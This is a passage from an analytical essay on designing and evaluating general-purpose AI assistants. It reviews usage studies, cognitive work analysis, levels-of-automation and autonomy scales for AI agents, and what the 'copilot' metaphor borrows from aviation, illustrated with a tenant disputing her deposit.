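They also rated the stakes, which a count of topics would miss. Of the conversations they could assess, they rated 12% as high-stakes, meaning the task was irreversible or had major public, financial or legal impact. Another 44% had consequences for outsiders or were hard to undo. About 24% of conversations in legal and financial guidance were high-stakes. A task list would leave out the 34% of conversations that had no actionable task.

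The ratings depend on how accurately the model labelled the conversations. Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations, found 56% agreement, and refined their instructions until the two sets matched completely. Because they tested the final instructions on the same ten conversations, the perfect match does not show how well the model labelled the rest.

A larger problem is that past requests, even 250,000 of them, may not represent what people ask for at other times. The two weeks that Shao and colleagues studied began ten days after the US tax deadline. Anthropic reports that tax requests were eight times as common on the day before that deadline as on an average day in May. A developer who relied on Shao and colleagues' sample would underestimate how often people ask about tax.

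The requests also change with the product and its users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image feature. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, partly because coding moved to another Anthropic product.

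OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. This count is cumulative, so it could not fall. Still, a list of tasks based on new users would miss much of what the same people do later.

A list based on how people use one assistant may not suit another either. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), creative writing and editing made up 3.5% of conversations among less active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but 21.6% among less active users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI warns that its *Signals individual data* (2026) leave out enterprise accounts, which hospital staff might well use.

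The categories can also hide tasks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They sorted the conversations with OpenAI's 24 categories, and again with a program that grouped them without preset categories. In the program's results, translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, and religious questions were prominent there and in Nigeria. OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" category includes questions about both religious practice and symptoms, although wrong answers to them do different kinds of harm. The volunteers were online gig workers, so the shares may not hold for their countries, but the categories would be just as coarse for other users.

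Researchers do not agree on what counts as one task. Several use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's classification of work, but *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic matched conversations to its detailed tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI matched them to broader activities. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant, the average conversation contained 1.68 work activities based on what the user wanted and 3.26 based on what the assistant did.

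Some requests do not break into steps. One of the researchers on the four-country study read 400 conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections. Nearly all contained a request, and the personal details were part of it. A Brazilian user pasted a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described a religious role that a health condition was making hard to fulfil. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that by then the question was "no longer about the verse". Classifying the conversation by task would put it under religion or health and miss what the person needed.

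Usage data are more useful for deciding which work to analyse first. An analyst could use the figures from Shao and colleagues to start with legal and financial guidance, and study renting or tax as a domain, including events that have not yet come up in anyone's conversations.

### Narrowing the product

If a developer restricts the assistant, for example to questions about one hospital's approved medicines, an analyst can write the hierarchy much as she would for any other pharmacy tool. Because users can still type anything, she has to add one function for handling requests outside that scope, such as a nurse's question about her own prescription.

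Of the four approaches, this gives the analyst the firmest boundary, but it protects people only while they stay within that boundary. If the assistant declines to answer the nurse's question, she may ask a general chatbot on her phone, which the hospital's analysis does not cover. Many users presumably value general chatbots because they do not have to find the right tool for each question.

### Ecological interfaces for agents

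Designers have also tried to show users the constraints directly. Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen presented in 1992, puts the constraints of the work domain on the screen so that an operator can see when something breaks them. Suppose a display shows the flow of water into and out of a tank, along with the water level. If the flows are equal but the level is falling, the operator can see that water is escaping somewhere, even if no designer thought of that leak.

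Simkute and colleagues suggested using the approach for generative AI within a given work domain. In programming, for example, an assistant could offer anything from a plain outline of the code to finished lines, depending on the programmer's progress, and arrange these levels on the screen.

*From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) extends it to AI agents. Users would see a live map instead of a progress bar, with four levels: their own goal, the agent's plan, its tools, and the data and code it is running. Before carrying out the sub-goals, the agent would also have to show how it had interpreted them and get approval.

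For the tenant whose agent is trying to recover her deposit, the top level would be the deposit and the second might include an offer to settle for less. She could see that offer coming and stop it, which she could not do by reading the agent's emails one at a time. But if she must make her claim by Friday and the agent does not know this, the map would not show the problem, because the deadline is a constraint on the dispute and the map describes only what the agent is doing.

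The tank display works because the physics of water does not depend on the control system's goal. Simões-Marques's hierarchy has no such independent check, and he reports no test with users. Adding the deadline, the documents and the tenant's other options to the screen would bring the design closer to the original idea, but somebody would first have to analyse tenancy disputes.

### What designers lose without an analysis

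Trainers can use an analysis of the work to decide what to teach. Naikar and her colleagues used cognitive work analysis to define what a training system for F/A-18 fighter aircraft needed, and to develop ways of teaching F-111 crews to detect and recover from errors. Without such an analysis, training in using assistants tends towards general advice, such as to check important answers. A pharmacist could instead learn which questions about doses to look up in a reference book whatever the assistant replies.

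Analysing the work also helps designers predict errors. An analyst can list the steps of a task and ask what happens if somebody skips one, does it too late or does it to the wrong item, and researchers have proposed predicting errors in giving medicines this way. The abstraction hierarchy shows which purposes a failed object or a wrong answer would affect. Nobody can do this for a chatbot as a whole, but developers can look for errors in the requests they think of or have already seen.

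Finally, analysing the work provides a standard for evaluation. Kovesdi describes a safety-related digital upgrade at a US nuclear plant, for which researchers drew decision ladders, diagrams of the information and decisions that lead to an action. They used these to set performance criteria for the important steps that operators would still do by hand. A hospital could use the same method to require that pharmacists catch a dangerous combination of medicines even when the assistant has missed it.

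Evaluators of a general assistant have to choose the test tasks themselves, and an analysis of renting would give them better grounds for choosing. If it showed that a missed deadline ends most claims, evaluators testing tenancy advice would have to include tenants who never mention a date, and fail any answer that left the deadline out.

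## Levels of automation and the scales proposed to replace them

A designer can learn from an analysis of tenancy disputes which mistakes end a claim, but she still has to decide how much of the tenant's work to give the assistant. Human factors researchers have mostly approached that decision by ranking levels of automation.

### Ten levels for an undersea robot

The best-known ranking goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on undersea vehicles that people steer from a distance. Nobody could then build an undersea robot that worked alone, and failures at sea were expensive, so the practical question was how much help a computer could give the operator. In the simplified form that later researchers used, the ten levels are roughly these:

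1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then tells the person what it did.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its own rules call for it.
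10. It chooses and acts with no input from the person.

These levels mostly describe choosing and acting, so in 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rated four stages separately: gathering information, interpreting it, selecting a decision and acting on it. A tool like Conflict Probe, which predicts that two aircraft will come too close, would rate high on the first two stages because it gathers and interprets data with little help from the controller. If it proposes no solution, it is at level 1 on the other two.

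Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant their 2000 model as a design procedure. The designer picks a level of automation for each stage of information processing and asks how it would affect people's workload, awareness, complacency and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how harmful a bad outcome would be, and revises the levels if necessary. The procedure assumes that each level has predictable effects on people.

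In the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a panel recommended high levels of automation for decisions with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier decisions, it advised designers to go no further than level 4, where the system suggests a preferred option. *Automation*, a chapter of the FAA's 2003 design standard, ranked levels of automation from high to low.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people run a simulated control task in which the person, the computer or both could generate options, choose one and carry it out. Automating the last step helped people most while the automation worked but made it harder for them to recover when it failed, as the theory would predict. But people had better situation awareness and less workload when the computer did the choosing. When people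 and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone, so sharing the work was not a safe compromise in this experiment.

### Why some engineers gave up on levels

A working group on flight deck automation told the FAA in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) that several airlines had tried using levels of automation in training and daily operations, starting with rigid definitions in a simple ranking. After some experience, the airlines concluded that no such ranking existed. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director (a display that shows them how to steer) on and off independently. One pilot may steer by hand while the throttle works automatically, and another may use the autopilot and set the thrust by hand. It is hard to say which is using the higher level. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots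 could choose the combination that suited the situation.

The working group had a similar doubt about telling confused pilots to switch off all the automation. Depending on the aircraft and the situation, a crew might do better to disengage the autopilot but leave the automatic throttle on.

Drilling engineers were harsher about levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014 where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, spoke about automation. His technical group had discussed the levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said they did. When Jamieson checked that he had understood, Chapman replied that the levels were not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. Silence is weak evidence, and the story comes from critics of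 the scale, but the scale was supposed to help engineers like these.

Jamieson and Skraaning's own objection concerns prediction. In 1985, Price warned that dividing work between people and machines in this way would require large amounts of data on human performance, adjusted to each new design, and that such data would probably never exist. Jamieson and Skraaning think he was right, and that after 65 years the trouble is as likely to come from "faulty concepts" as from missing facts. They also list design questions that levels do not address, including whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should handle the dialogue with the agents.

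David Kaber, who ran the 1999 experiment with Endsley, defended levels of automation in a 2018 article that opened a special journal issue. He conceded that experiments had given inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argued that levels are handy and that researchers should keep them until they have something better. As a remedy, he proposed adding to each level a description of how people's performance, workload and awareness respond, both normally and when something goes wrong.

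His example was the scale of driving automation from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). US regulators have adopted it. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver must take over on request. According to EE World, an engineering news site, Kaber argued that the driver should do more navigating and monitoring at this level than the SAE definition implies.

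In the slides *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) proposed using the original levels at the concept stage to list the feasible ways of dividing the work and predict their effects. A more detailed version of the levels would be used later, drawing on data from older or comparable systems. This is a sensible, more modest use of the scale, but it still depends on data, and the maker of an assistant that changes every few months can safely reuse little of the data from last year's version.

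Commentators on the 2018 article disagreed. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that refining his model of the trade-off between routine benefits and failures could meet some of the concerns about its use in design. Sheridan, who had helped invent the scale, was less hopeful. He had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than expected, and in his commentary he wrote that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Kaber's slides summarise Neelam Naikar's objection that a level records who does what at one moment but not who could do it. This omission matters a great deal for a chatbot, because the user and the assistant can each attempt almost any part of the work.

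### Ten minutes of chat on the scale

Suppose the tenant whose landlord has offered her £600 of her £900 deposit uses an assistant that can access her email. The table shows where each of her requests falls on the ten-level scale.

| Minute | What she asks for | What the assistant does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Her options | Lists five, from accepting the offer to going to court | 2 |
| 2 | The ones worth the trouble for £300 | Keeps two | 3 |
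| 3 | The better of the two | Recommends the deposit scheme's dispute service | 4 |
| 4 | An email to tell the landlord | Drafts it, and sends it once she approves | 5 |
| 7 | Help with his replies, with a report on each | Answers the first one, then tells her what it wrote | 7 |
| 9 | Time to think it over alone | Nothing | 1 |

The user's interactions with the assistant have covered six of the ten levels without her changing a setting. The average level is about 3.7, close to recommending an option, which does not reflect that the assistant wrote to her landlord without asking her first.

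Small differences in wording can change the level of automation. If her first message had been "What should I do?", the assistant might have recommended one option without showing her the other four. Even in response to her actual request for a list, it might have added a recommendation. The level is therefore as hard to predict as the assistant's reply.

A single reply can also belong at several levels. The email waits for her approval, so sending it is at level 5. But the assistant chose which facts to include, how firm to sound and what deadline to set. It offered no alternatives and will explain these choices only if she asks, which is closer to level 8. Recording the email as level 5 would leave out the choices that could harm her most.

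Classical systems can also change level during use. Pilots change it on every flight, and researchers have proposed systems that adjust the level to the operator's state or the situation. But designers of these systems know the possible settings in advance, and trainers can teach operators to use them. The scale's main purpose was to help designers choose a level before building a system, which nobody can do for a chat assistant.

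A levels-of-automation scale may still be useful for single replies. The theory suggests that a user will look less hard for other options after a recommendation than after a list, which researchers could easily test. Irons and colleagues found a similar effect, in which people missed more wrong answers when shown an AI explanation endorsing the answer than when shown the relevant paragraphs.

### Five roles for the user

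The most widely used new scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), rates an AI agent by what it leaves for the user to do. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to act without the user's involvement. It illustrates the scale's five levels with one agent and one request, for a report on generative AI use in the United States.

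| Level | User's role | What the user can do | What the agent does for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the whole job | Suggests searches, summarises a source on request, completes lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, changes the agent's work, takes over at any point | Reads and summarises sources while the user works on hypotheses and data |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments, pauses the agent, asks for changes | Plans and does the research, and asks which areas to explore further |
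| 4 | Approver | Signs off important actions, supplies things such as passwords | Shows its plan without asking for comments, and works until something blocks it |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log, or presses an emergency off switch | Delivers a finished report |

Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse because the agent does most of the work at both. When choosing the report's format, a level 3 agent might ask the user what the report needs to achieve, while a level 4 agent picks a bullet-pointed document and asks the user to approve or reject it.

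Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and environment the same in all five versions to show that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on simple jobs. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on an agent's tools, so an agent that can only use a calculator has little of it, but that agent has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching.

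The separation holds up well in practice. For example, Claude Code's permission modes let the same model ask the user before most actions or work without asking. The separation also helps correct marketing that treats more autonomy as progress in itself.

Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an independent body, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these, with a quicker procedure for minor updates.

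A certificate would handle the tenant's ten minutes better than a rating does because it sets a maximum level. She could change levels as she liked, but an agent certified for level 4 would have to stop before any important action. The air traffic panel proposed a similar limit in 1998. The weak point is deciding which actions are important, and Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions need approval.

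Their method for measuring autonomy is less convincing. In an "assisted evaluation", an agent's level depends on how much help it needs to reach a required success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches that rate, it is at level 5. If not, a user starts approving or rejecting its actions, then gives advice, and so on until the agent passes.

Suppose the required rate is 80%, and the agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, which puts it at level 3. If the developer installs a better model that succeeds on 82% alone, the agent moves to level 5, although it still consults the user at the same points. The old agent might also have reached level 5 on an easier set of tasks. So the test largely measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that acts without asking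 and often fails could get a low rating because it needs so much help.

The five roles describe much of what a user can do, but little of what users will do. Feng and colleagues call the scale descriptive and leave psychological problems, such as how to stop an approver from approving everything unread, as open questions. A label like "approver" is still useful to a tenant or a company buyer, just as a driver needs to know whether the car will brake by itself.

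### Two dimensions, or four

All the scales described so far have one dimension, so more automation means less human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected this trade-off in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He rates computer automation and human control separately, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer frames the picture, taps to refocus, sees the result at once and can delete it.

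The chat assistant fits Shneiderman's scheme better than it fits a single scale of automation levels, because it can write the whole email while the tenant can still change every word. But she may not know which words to change, and then she has little control in practice. Researchers could use the scheme to make predictions about people only if they measured control by what users manage to do with it, such as how many planted errors they correct.

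Other researchers added a rating for generality, which the classical scales did not need. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. The levels rate how well a system performs compared with skilled people and, separately, whether it does so in one narrow area or across many. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, so each agent gets a profile instead of a single rank.

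Generality is worth rating because it is where assistants differ most from autopilots. It might also predict how far users carry their trust from one subject to another, but these scales classify systems, not their users, and do not establish how large that effect is.

Morris and colleagues also attached risks to their levels of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to define and measure agents, reports that they associate the first level with over-reliance. This risk concerns how people behave, but the classical findings suggest that people also over-rely on machines that do far more of the work, so over-reliance does not distinguish the first level from the others.

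The survey sets several scales side by side, and their labels are easy to confuse. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A manager who hears that an agent is "level 3, consultant" could easily picture a system that waits for questions, when it actually leads the work and asks her opinion.

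### A level for each kind of action

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack-test software, keeps more of the old theory. It adapts the decision and action stages of the 2000 model into five levels and sets a maximum level for each class of action in each phase of the software's life. At level 2, for example, the machine prepares an action but carries it out only after a person approves it. The framework also distinguishes the people involved by their authority, their competence and how quickly they must act. An operator approves individual actions, while a supervisor decides which actions need approval.

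This suits general-purpose agents because the level is set for each class of action rather than for the agent or the conversation. The tenant could let her agent read and sort her email on its own, require approval for every message to the landlord, and forbid it to accept any settlement. Those limits would stay the same however she worded her requests in minute 7. Somebody has to list the classes of action first. That list is manageable in software security but would be incomplete for an agent that can use any website, although a default rule of asking for approval before any unlisted action would cover the gaps.

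The paper also sets conditions that an operator must meet for approvals to count as oversight. This brings it closer than most of the new scales to the classical concern with people, but the findings about operators it relies on come from elsewhere, not from the levels.

### Comparing levels in an experiment

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether an agent's level of autonomy affects people. In it, 450 Americans supplied real personal information, some of which they did not want others to know. An agent then represented each of them in a simulated group chat, either with colleagues or with relatives planning a trip. One version of the agent needed the participant's approval for every message. Another sent messages automatically but stopped for approval when a separate model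 detected something potentially sensitive. The third sent every message automatically, and the participant could only watch.

People with the middle version felt more in control than those who approved every message, although a ranking would suggest middling results for that version. They also reported fewer privacy concerns and more trust, and were better at identifying messages that leaked their information. People who could only watch did not differ significantly from those who approved everything in privacy concerns, trust or willingness to use the agent.

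One likely reason is that the middle version's pauses helped people see which messages deserved attention. The result may depend on how good the detector is, since any leak it missed would go out without a pause. The study was also short (12 to 15 minutes), its companions were largely scripted, and it mostly measured feelings. Even so, the result is a problem for any scale that treats autonomy and control as opposites, and it gives Shneiderman's two dimensions some support. The benefit seems to have come from when the agent asked, which a level number does not specify.

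### Who uses the new scales

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used Feng and colleagues' levels to help decide which systems counted as agents. It required systems to be at least level 2, among other criteria, and included 30 of the 95 candidates screened. Kevin Feng is one of the index's researchers, so this is not an independent endorsement of the levels. The team used public information and did not test the agents' behaviour.

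Their threshold shows how loosely the scales correspond. They equated Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate autonomy, in which an agent does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions, with level 2, in which user and agent plan and work together. Zhang and colleagues used the same definition to build an agent that interrupts people only when it detects a risk, which puts it at level 4 on Feng's scale.

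*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps organisations sort the agents they build for themselves by risk, also adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls as the level rises. That is a reasonable default, but risk does not always rise with the level. Feng and colleagues themselves consider a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval to be similarly risky. An organisation that relaxed its controls for the level 4 agent would therefore be relying on that one approval.

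## The copilot comparison

Most users will never see an agent's autonomy level, but they do see the product's name, and they can infer from it how they are supposed to divide the work with the agent. The best-known such name is "copilot", which comes from aviation.

### From Weiser's objection to the "AI employee"

Mark Weiser, who headed the computer science laboratory at the research centre Xerox PARC, objected to the idea of a computer copilot long before AI copilots became products. In *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (1992), the slides of a talk at an MIT Media Lab event, he compared two ways for a computer to help a pilot. An agent would be like a copilot, which watches the aircraft's systems, answers questions and calls out "go right and down" before a collision. He preferred a "simpler, better airplane", with displays that keep the pilot aware of nearby traffic all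 the time, so that she would be no more likely to hit another aircraft than to walk into a wall.

Some of Weiser's objections are dated, such as his doubt that computers could understand ordinary speech and his question of whether somebody would have to solve artificial intelligence first. Others still apply. He thought people seldom know exactly what they want and find out by muddling through, which makes it hard to instruct a helper. Weiser (1993), in *The World is not a Desktop*, added that people look through a good tool, as they look through eyeglasses, and that a computer they have to talk to takes up too much of their attention. He also disliked the hierarchy of master and servant, but he granted that an agent is the better model for some jobs, such as filtering information.

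The software industry later adopted the word "copilot" anyway. According to Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026), a blog post on the word's history, GitHub and OpenAI previewed GitHub Copilot in June 2021 and presented it as a second programmer sitting beside the first. In 2023 Microsoft gave the name to assistants in Windows and its office software, and to its chatbot Bing Chat. The news site Ars Technica counted roughly a dozen products with the name.

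The post argues that companies benefit from the ambiguity of "copilot" because they can tell investors that the product does real mental work while assuring users that they remain in command. This is an interpretation of the marketing and doesn't show what the companies intend.

More recent marketing often presents AI as more than a copilot. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, report that Microsoft has promoted "autonomous agents" as a way to "scale your team", and that the bank BNY Mellon describes "digital employees" in its payments team. In their survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 31% said their leaders presented AI as employees or teammates, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on charts of its staff or workflows. These newer terms describe the user as a supervisor, with AI that works for her while she does something else,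 rather than beside her as a copilot would.

### What Sellen and Horvitz take from aviation

Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz made the best-known case for the word in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Both work at Microsoft, so their employer has a commercial interest in the name, although they spend much of the article on what can go wrong. They think people who hear "co-pilot" will expect a partner that:

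1. works under human direction and oversight;
2. communicates in fluent conversation;
3. has some agency and motivation of its own in working towards shared goals;
4. can help with a broad range of problems, and has particular skills that add to the pilot's;
5. acts as a backup, helping to monitor the situation and taking over tasks when needed.

Sellen and Horvitz consider the first point the most important. The pilot makes the critical decisions, assigns and withdraws the copilot's duties, and understands the whole flight better than the copilot.

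They then draw four lessons from aviation and other automated work, the first of which is about vigilance. In a classic study, even highly motivated people found it hard to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Jobs that consist mainly of monitoring are also stressful, so people who only oversee AI systems may miss problems and enjoy their work less.

The second lesson is that taking over is hard for someone who has not been following the work. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet out of control.

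The third is loss of skill. Airlines train pilots in simulators with deliberate faults so that they can still fly by hand and diagnose problems. Sellen and Horvitz say that researchers understand very little about which skills people will lose by handing parts of their work to AI.

The last lesson is about trust. Besides automation bias, Sellen and Horvitz describe a case of too much trust in a person. In the 1977 Tenerife accident, the deadliest in aviation history, junior KLM crew members were reluctant to challenge their captain.

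Sellen and Horvitz recommend that designers limit how much a system does before it involves the user, and that they consider having the AI check the person's work, as a spellchecker does. Users should be able to choose how closely they oversee the system, because light oversight may be enough when the stakes are low and its behaviour is well understood. To protect skills, Sellen and Horvitz suggest systems that coach people, so that they keep what they learn when the system is off. To help people trust a system the right amount, they want developers to show new users examples of correct and incorrect output, and to calibrate the system's confidence in its answers.

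They also want designers to reinforce a clear hierarchy with the human in charge, because it makes explicit who is accountable. They accept that human oversight does not always improve results, since machines can be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses.

Apart from Tenerife, nearly all of the aviation evidence concerns autopilots, not copilots. Sellen and Horvitz in effect use the human copilot as the goal for designers and the autopilot as a warning. Most of their advice would be just as sensible without the copilot comparison. Only the Tenerife case depends on it, and that case complicates the advice about hierarchy. The KLM crew knew the captain was in charge, and the trouble was that they deferred to him. An assistant modelled on a good copilot would have to leave the decision to the user and still object when she is wrong.

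### The assistant in the copilot's seat

| A human copilot | A general-purpose AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Holds a licence | Has none, and exam scores are a poor substitute |
| Has trained in the same procedures as the captain | Follows its developer's instructions, which the user usually cannot see |
| Sees the same instruments | Has only what the user types or connects to it |
| Can fly the aircraft alone | Can finish some jobs alone, including some the user could not do |
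| Is expected to speak up | Can object, but usually only in reply to a message |
| Shares the risk | Has nothing to lose |

Shared procedures let two pilots who have never met work together, because each knows which checks and callouts to expect from the other and can notice when a callout is missing. A user and an assistant have no such procedures, so the user has no particular reason to notice that the assistant has not mentioned a deadline.

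Speaking up also depends on having the same information as the person being warned. A copilot can see the altimeter and warn the captain without being asked. If the tenant must claim her deposit by Friday, a chat assistant can warn her only if she has mentioned something that reveals the date, and only while she is using it. An agent that can read her email might find the deadline without her mentioning it. In this respect, some agents are more like human copilots than the first products called copilots were.

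A human copilot is a good backup because each pilot can do the other's job. The copilot can land if the captain falls ill, and the captain can take the controls if the copilot makes a mistake. The tenant has no such backup if her assistant gets a letter wrong.

The difference in risk affects who answers for a mistake. One manager whom Wiles and colleagues interviewed said of an AI employee's errors, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". Sellen and Horvitz note that people take most of the blame for accidents with automated systems, even when the systems are poorly designed.

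### Whether the user resembles a pilot

The tenant has a captain's authority, since only she can accept the landlord's £600, and she also bears the consequences. But the comparison assumes the captain knows more about the whole task than the copilot, and the tenant may know less than the assistant about nearly every part of the dispute except her own circumstances. A solicitor who uses the same assistant to draft a letter about a deposit is much closer to a captain.

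The tenant is more like a client deciding what to do on the advice of a solicitor who knows more than she does. That comparison would also mislead her if she took it literally, because a solicitor, unlike the assistant, has a licence and answers to a regulator.

Organisations can try to make their staff more like pilots. Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop*, an article for managers, advises companies to appoint a "Captain" who owns the final stage of AI-assisted work for thirty days, then pass the role to someone else. It also suggests corrupting the input data or slowing down the model every quarter and timing how long the Captain takes to notice. These rehearsals are a sensible idea to borrow from aviation, particularly the corrupted data, because a plausible wrong answer is harder to spot than a slow model. Appointing a Captain is less useful by itself. Airline captains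 have years of training, while a thirty-day rotation spreads experience across the team but gives each person little of it.

### Autopilots and head-up displays

In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, most of whom also work at Microsoft, suggest that the user may not stay in command. They expect developers to reduce factual errors, and worry more about work with no single right answer, such as deciding what to put in a summary. People tend to accept the first option that is good enough. If an assistant always supplies one, they may stop judging the work for themselves, and different people's work may become more alike.

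Their prototype helps people shortlist items in a spreadsheet. The AI suggests criteria and sorts the rows, then adds "provocations", short comments on the weaknesses of its own criteria. For someone choosing a flat, a provocation might point out that sorting by rent ignores heating bills. This makes the assistant rather like a copilot who speaks up. The paper presents a design and a research agenda, but does not test whether the comments make people think harder. It also cites the psychologist Daniel Willingham, who concluded that critical thinking depends on knowledge of the subject. If that is right, provocations will help a solicitor more than a tenant, who may not know enough to judge them.

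"Autopilot" here describes what happens to the user's work, and it fits the classical account of how people pay less attention to a reliable machine. It describes the assistant less well, because the assistant has no single function like holding an altitude. As a guide for choosing tasks, the term suits routine work with a clear result that someone can check, such as converting a list of dates to one format.

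*Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (Litt, 2025) returns to Weiser's argument. A head-up display (HUD) projects information such as the horizon and altitude onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. Litt compares it to a spellchecker, which underlines a misspelt word without starting a conversation. When fixing a bug, he has sometimes found it more useful to have AI build a tool that shows how his program runs than to ask an agent for the fix. The tool also let him notice problems he had not been looking for.

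Litt suggests delegating routine, predictable work and giving experts better displays when they want exceptional results. His aviation example is a pilot who lets the autopilot fly straight and level but takes manual control after hitting a flock of birds. The rule is reasonable, but routine work is also where people stop paying attention. A display also helps only if the user can interpret it. A timeline of the tenant's dispute, with Friday marked in red, would help her more than a chat that never mentioned the date, but she would still need someone to write the claim.

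*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of assistant by having twenty people use both for real spreadsheet and visual design tasks. One assistant tried to do the whole task. The other automated only trivial or repetitive steps and showed people where to click for the rest. People completed more tasks with the guided version and rated it higher for control, usefulness and learning, especially on exploratory and creative tasks. The fully automatic version saved time on simpler visual tasks.

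The researchers built the automatic version to attempt full automation every time, as products of the time did. It sometimes failed on complex requests, for instance by colouring a whole sheet instead of the selected values. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, so the automatic version's lead on simple tasks might now extend to harder ones. The finding about learning is more likely to last, because people who do none of the steps get no practice at them. Some participants found the guidance too detailed for tasks they already knew, which is another reason to let users choose.

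### What a name changes

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people rely on the same assistant differently when it is called "copilot" rather than something else. The closest evidence about a name from aviation concerns cars. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey that asked 2,005 American drivers what would be safe to do while using driver-assistance systems. Each driver heard two of five real product names, without the car brand. All five systems needed an attentive driver.

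*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019), a summary from the US road safety institute that ran the survey, reports that 48% of those asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other names, including Nissan's "ProPilot Assist", so having "pilot" in the name was not enough to produce the same effect. Some drivers had probably already heard of Tesla's Autopilot, and the survey cannot separate the effect of the name from that of its reputation. It also asked for opinions and did not observe anyone driving.

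NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part. It described a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It also judged Tesla's controls and warnings insufficient in some circumstances, so the name "Autopilot" was at most one of several causes.

Descriptions can also affect how people judge a conversational system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 260 people planned a trip with what they thought was an AI system. A hidden person wrote the replies without knowing which description each participant had seen. Some descriptions suggested high competence, such as a shrewd executive, and others low competence, such as a toddler. People who expected less competence rated the same quality of service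 higher and were keener to use it again. In a separate study, people who had not yet tried the systems preferred those that sounded competent. "Copilot" probably sounds competent too, so the name may attract users whom the product then disappoints. However, the experiment measured people's opinions of the system, not whether they caught its mistakes.

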